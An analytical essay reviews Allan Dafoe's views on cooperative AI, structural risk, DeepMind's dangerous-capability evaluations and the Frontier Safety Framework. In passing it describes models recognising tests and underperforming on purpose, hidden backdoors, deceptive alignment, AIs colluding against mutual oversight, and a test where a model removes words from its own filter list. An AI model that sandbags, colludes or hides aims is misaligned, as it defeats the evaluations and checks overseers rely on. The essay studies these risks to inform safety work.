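AI may also help people agree. Dafoe's example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Members criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it.

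To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. In other groups, the gap between the share of members who supported a position and the share who opposed it grew by about eight percentage points after mediation, which means that the groups became less divided. The gap didn't change when people only read each other's opinions. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population, although opinions on Brexit did not move.

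Dafoe accurately described the machine as better at articulating a consensus than the people it competed with, but the margin was modest and the human mediators were not professionals. Group members' views converged in a similar way when a human's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the machine's speed and scale. It takes seconds to write a statement, compared with minutes for a person, and could in theory serve hundreds of people at once, though they tested it only on groups of up to five.

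*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by the scholar Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation. For Dafoe's purposes, a more serious limitation is that participants didn't have to give anything up or keep any promises. A statement that five strangers can endorse may help them understand each other, but rival governments also need a reason to trust each other to keep their word.

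### Will AGI cooperate by default?

Dafoe uses the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that as AI approaches AGI, its cooperative skill will grow until AIs can solve the world's coordination problems. He associates it with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. If it is correct, nobody needs to invest specifically in cooperative AI, because people can concentrate on alignment and leave the rest to AGI.

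AIs do have some advantages. They can exchange far more information than people can, and a developer can test copies of a model to show how it will behave. Shulman has suggested that two rivals' AIs could jointly build a third AI, each check that it has no secret bias, and then hand decisions over to it.

Dafoe's main doubt is that AIs may be opaque to one another. People share a biology and a fairly narrow range of goals, and they can often read each other's faces. Most people would refuse to bet everything on a coin toss, but an AI might accept. One AI could in principle inspect another's internal workings, but few negotiators would let a rival do that. The inspection could also miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that completely changes a model's behaviour. Shulman's proposal depends on solving this problem.

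Models might instead judge each other by their behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. In one version, both models complete the same benchmark, and each then receives a prompt describing how similar their decision-making is. This could help honest agents recognise each other, but a model with a backdoor could give ordinary answers until something triggered it.

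Better cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when criminals work together or firms fix prices. Wiblin pointed out that people have become much better at cooperating with one another, and that animals, which cannot negotiate, have suffered for it in factory farms. Dafoe said this might also be a warning for humans, who might lose their place as trading partners and decision makers if AIs cooperated much better with each other than with people. He thinks collusion between AIs is probably one of the biggest safety drawbacks of better cooperation, since many alignment techniques rely on AI systems to check one another.

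In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argued that gains in the ability to coerce others tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperation add up. They noted that nuclear weapons had made leaders more cautious and had not led to more destruction. But in the interview Dafoe said that the expected harm from nuclear brinkmanship had arguably been greater than the harm from the world wars. If so, the gains in coercive power did not cancel out, and the world has avoided greater destruction partly by luck.

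### Which skills should come first?

In 2023, Dafoe co-wrote *Levels of AGI* with Meredith Ringel Morris and others to rigorously define a term that critics called vague. AI has always been much better at some things than others, and there are many routes to AGI. AI might become superhuman at materials science while still an amateur at cooperation, or a skilled negotiator while still mediocre at physics. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people often imagine AGI instead as a single kind of system with human strengths and weaknesses.

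Some safety researchers would prefer AI to develop scientific skill before social skill, so that people could get new medicines and materials from systems too socially naive to outwit them. Dafoe said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued strongly for this view in the past, though he did not claim to speak for them. Dafoe prefers the opposite order. Rapid scientific progress would bring disruption as well as benefits, and he thinks the world would handle it better if AI had already helped people to cooperate.

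The better order depends on how well alignment is going. If a system might have hidden aims, an ability to understand and influence people would make it more dangerous. If it reliably serves its users, the greater danger is what those users will do to one another, and Dafoe's preference makes more sense. But in his two imagined futures, either alignment works or people know where it stops working. Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the argument is strongest when people wrongly believe that alignment works.

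Developers may not be able to choose the order in which models gain capabilities. Dafoe expects general models to outcompete narrow ones, because lessons from one subject improve performance in others, and the best language model for poetry is often also the best for history. A model that learns from almost everything people have written will pick up bargaining and chemistry together. A developer could add extra training in one of them, but its competitors would have reasons to add both. People have more choice over institutions such as enforceable contracts between agents, because they can build them without making the models more socially skilled. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's worry would also have less reason to oppose such institutions.

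## Structural risks and what one company can test

AI could do serious harm even if every model worked as intended and nobody used one for a crime. Dafoe calls this structural risk. In the second interview he agreed with Wiblin that it is mainly a problem for governments, because a company can't find it by testing a model. Testing models is a large part of his team's work, so structural risk limits what that work can achieve.

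### Misuse, accidents and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk because most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses a tool to do harm, as a fraudster might with a faked video. In an accident, a system does something its makers didn't intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Either way, one person could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Structural risk comes from the conditions in which people use a technology, such as competition between states, and a change in one person's behaviour would barely affect it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that the steepness of the slope may deserve more attention after an avalanche than whatever set off the snow.

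Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main historical example is the railway before the First World War. European armies planned to move troops by train, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians argue that this gave an advantage to whoever mobilised first and made mobilisation very hard to reverse. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war.

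In the interview, Dafoe also gave the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet leaders were legitimate, and their nuclear weapons had no flaw that mattered, but their rivalry led them to risk a nuclear war. This example fits the definition less well, since a more reckless leader on either side might have started a war. Still, a prudent leader can get through one crisis without making the next one less likely.

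What looks like an ordinary accident can also have structural causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

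The Uber case complicates Dafoe's view that structural risks need a government solution. The engineers were under pressure from the market, but also from inside the company, where managers could have reduced it. An AI company can likewise decide how much its safety staff depend on the people who want to launch a product.

### Why DeepMind sets structural risks aside

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI leaves out structural risks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They address only the first two. They argue that ordinary safety engineering should make severe mistakes rare, and that structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to create. Dafoe is one of the paper's 30 authors, though not one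 of its core contributors.

This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves out part of the 2019 argument. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that structural risk is an "upstream" category, because social conditions can make accidents and misuse more likely. Shah and colleagues do allow their areas to overlap and warn that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety. But a company that treats structural risk as someone else's problem may overlook the pressures that weaken its own work on misuse and misalignment.

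Dafoe thinks tests can't reveal structural risks because the effects depend on how the rest of society responds. An engineer in 1900 could have tested a locomotive's speed and brakes without learning anything about mobilisation plans. A laboratory could test whether a model can find submarines in sensor data, but not whether a nuclear power that feared for its submarines would strike first in a crisis. Most of the risks he listed in his first interview are of this kind.

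Only governments have the authority to change such conditions for everyone, and Dafoe thinks they must act together when a risk crosses borders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say countries would need to agree on the problem and where to draw lines, and have ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. They point out that rivals have managed this before, at least for a while, as with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

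But governments also compete with each other, and by responding to their rivals they create the structural risk that Dafoe wants them to solve. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage.

### What his team does test

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm. Dafoe co-wrote *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) with Mary Phuong and others at DeepMind, and the results he discussed on air were for Gemini 1.0. They are now of historical interest, and he already called the paper old in a sense. It covered four areas:

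- persuasion and deception
- cybersecurity
- self-proliferation, the ability to do the tasks needed to start new copies of a model like itself
- self-reasoning, the ability to understand its own situation and change it to reach a goal

DeepMind handled biological threats separately.

In one self-reasoning test, researchers ask the model about two historical events, one from before its training data ends and one from after, and allow it only one search. It should look up the later event, because it could have learned about the earlier one in training. To choose correctly, it has to know roughly when its training data ends and work out, without being told, that the later event came after that. In some versions, the researchers tell the model its cutoff date and the dates of both events. A model that succeeds only with this help can reason about its situation but doesn't know the facts about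 itself.

In another test, the model has to write a text such as an email while a filter blanks out some of the words it needs. It can search a simulated directory for the list of filtered words and delete those words from it. The researchers want to know whether the model notices that it is failing and tries to fix the cause.

Dafoe said that Gemini scored 3 out of 5 on persuasion, 2 on self-proliferation, and between 1 and 2 on both cybersecurity and self-reasoning. He called the overall scale very subjective, although the tests behind it were more quantitative. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the four areas than for judging how dangerous the model was.

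The team also asked forecasters from the Swift Centre, who have a record of accurate predictions, when models would reach certain scores. Developers can predict very precisely how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word, but not when it will become useful to a hacker. Dafoe thought the forecasts seemed reasonable. His opinion isn't evidence that they were accurate, but forecasts with dates can be checked later, which is hard to do with a vague impression.

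### When a test misses an ability

Testers try to measure the most a model can do in a dangerous area. If even its best performance is too weak to cause extreme harm, they can conclude that it is safe in that respect. But their tests may not bring out its best performance. Google's Project Naptime found that language models performed much better on cybersecurity tasks when researchers gave them tools, an interactive environment and room to reason. Dafoe said it often takes months of experiments to discover everything a model can do.

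A newer concern is that a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, a problem that better tools alone would not solve. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Wiblin objected that companies' safety policies fail if one test misses a dangerous ability. Dafoe's main answer was staged release, in which Google first lets its employees use a model, then a few trusted testers, then larger groups and finally the public. Even then, Google doesn't publish the weights of its frontier models, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy, so it can still add safeguards or change the model if users discover a dangerous ability.

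A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later, because people will keep copies. Dafoe accepted that open weights help scientists and developers, who can study and adapt the model. He also discussed Mark Zuckerberg's argument that good actors have more resources than bad ones and can outspend them. This works if defending against an attack costs about as much as making one, but not for a biological weapon that takes a vaccination campaign to stop, because the campaign costs far more than the weapon.

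Keeping a model's weights secret delays others for only a limited time. Dafoe cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost roughly $10 million two years later. He hoped that responsible developers would by then have much better models and use them for defence. That requires the leading developers to be responsible every time, and competition between them is one reason they might not be.

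He also wanted researchers to study what he calls "evals in the wild". For example, they could see whether cybersecurity firms spend their own money on a model, and how much it helps them. This is better evidence of real usefulness than a laboratory test, but it arrives later, so he suggested starting with early adopters. Academics and non-profits could do this work without a company's permission.

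### His guess about cyber capabilities

Dafoe said he could imagine "quite significant capabilities in cyber" in six, 12 or 18 months. His references to current events suggest that he was speaking in autumn 2024, so the 18 months would have ended around spring 2026.

Dafoe was broadly right. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks models completed rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's document, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber risk but not the critical level above it.

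On 30 September 2026, a few months after his window closed, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google first released it to vetted cyber defenders, without the usual guardrails. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports Google's statement that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

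Google followed Dafoe's recommendations closely when it released Argon in stages and gave defenders a head start. He had said in the interview that cyber capability is useful for defence as well as dangerous. But his guess was too vague to be a strong test of his judgement, since he never said what would count as significant.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy on what to do when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Dafoe co-wrote the announcement of the first version in May 2024. Wiblin described that version on air as six pages long and "kind of a promise" to write the full commitments later. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists the framework's subjects as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The second version, in February 2025, added deceptive alignment,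 in which a model hides aims that its developer didn't intend. A third version followed in September 2025.

The 20-page version 3.1 came out in April 2026 and was still the newest version five months later (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). It is built around critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert threshold just below each level indicates that a model may soon reach it. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google must make a safety case before a general release, arguing that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under the new version, Google also tracks some lower levels, where the harm could be significant but not severe.

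Several clauses in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) depend on what other developers do. The framework warns that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. It recommends very strong security for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost, but adds that the whole field must adopt such security.

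Under another clause, if a rival has released a model that is equally good at helping hackers and has weaker safeguards, Google may count this in favour of releasing its own model, because hackers could already use the rival's. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one lowers the standard for the rest, and none of them can raise it alone. This is a structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it, and Google's policy would contribute to it.

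Google doesn't list the comparison with rivals among the factors for releasing models that speed up AI research, although it may still match its security to theirs. One of the thresholds for such models comes closer to measuring a structural effect than any ordinary test. A model crosses it when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google may judge this from its own progress as well as from evaluations. In its report on Argon, Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it.

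### Who decides?

Wiblin objected that companies have an enormous conflict of interest when they decide whether their own models are safe enough to sell. Dafoe replied that governments, outside evaluators and non-profits should all have a role, and that Google's framework was a first attempt at a common standard. He mentioned the company's discussions with the British and American AI safety institutes and its part in founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety standards.

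Google has made some progress on outside testing. The Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks. But Google still makes the final decision. The framework's governance section is one paragraph that refers to internal reviews and names no committee or official. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls it an improvement but says the governance section is thin and the framework relies too much on internal judgement.

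In 2026, Google also began moving its 90-person AI responsibility team, which helps assess its models, out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The article reports that critics fear for the team's independence and access. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, describes the new division as responsible for public policy and relations with governments. Distance from the people who build Gemini could make the team more independent of them, but a division that defends Google's interests to governments has reasons to prefer reassuring results.

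Wiblin then raised a complaint he hears from campaigners for a pause in AI development, that companies are exposing everyone, including people in countries with no say over the companies, to a possible disaster without asking. Dafoe took the concern seriously and mentioned citizens' juries, in which a representative group studies a technology and advises on it. He denied that companies were acting without any democratic involvement, pointing to the free press, non-profits that take positions and government agencies that examine the technology. He also said that companies should make sure people see the benefits of AI, such as its use in science.

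These are ways to influence a decision, but none of his examples lets the public refuse. Benefits don't amount to consent either, though they may explain why many people would give it. His answer is weakest for people abroad, who can't vote for the governments that regulate Google.

### Are the commitments cheap talk?

Wiblin's last objection was that almost every AI company said it wanted binding rules, but none had yet lobbied for a specific law that would significantly burden it. Dafoe thought this was too stark. He cited commitments that Google had made at the White House and at summits in Britain and South Korea, and said he was impressed by how seriously its staff worked to fulfil them. He also said that the Frontier Safety Framework was not "cheap talk". But Google made all of these commitments voluntarily, so they don't show that it has lobbied for a binding law.

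In game theory, a statement is "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by saying it and isn't bound by it. Dafoe has a case on the first criterion, because Google gave up or postponed revenue when it held back Argon. But a company that expected hackers to abuse its model would also have had commercial reasons to hold it back.

His other example was the European Union's code of practice, which was still under negotiation when he spoke. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Google agreed to sign it in July 2025, though it complained that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Google's agreement is better evidence for Dafoe than the earlier promises, though accepting a code that supports an existing law is still easier than campaigning for a new law.

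The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is evidence against Dafoe's view. Google released the model to the public as an experimental version without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in South Korea. Google said it was fulfilling them. But calling a release experimental doesn't make the model less capable, and a safety report is most useful to outsiders before millions of people can use the model.

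In February 2025, on the day it published the second version of the framework, Google also removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika referred to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Dafoe's theory of competition predicts this kind of change, which gives outsiders a reason to want laws as well as promises. Google says in the framework that it may change its approach as it learns more.
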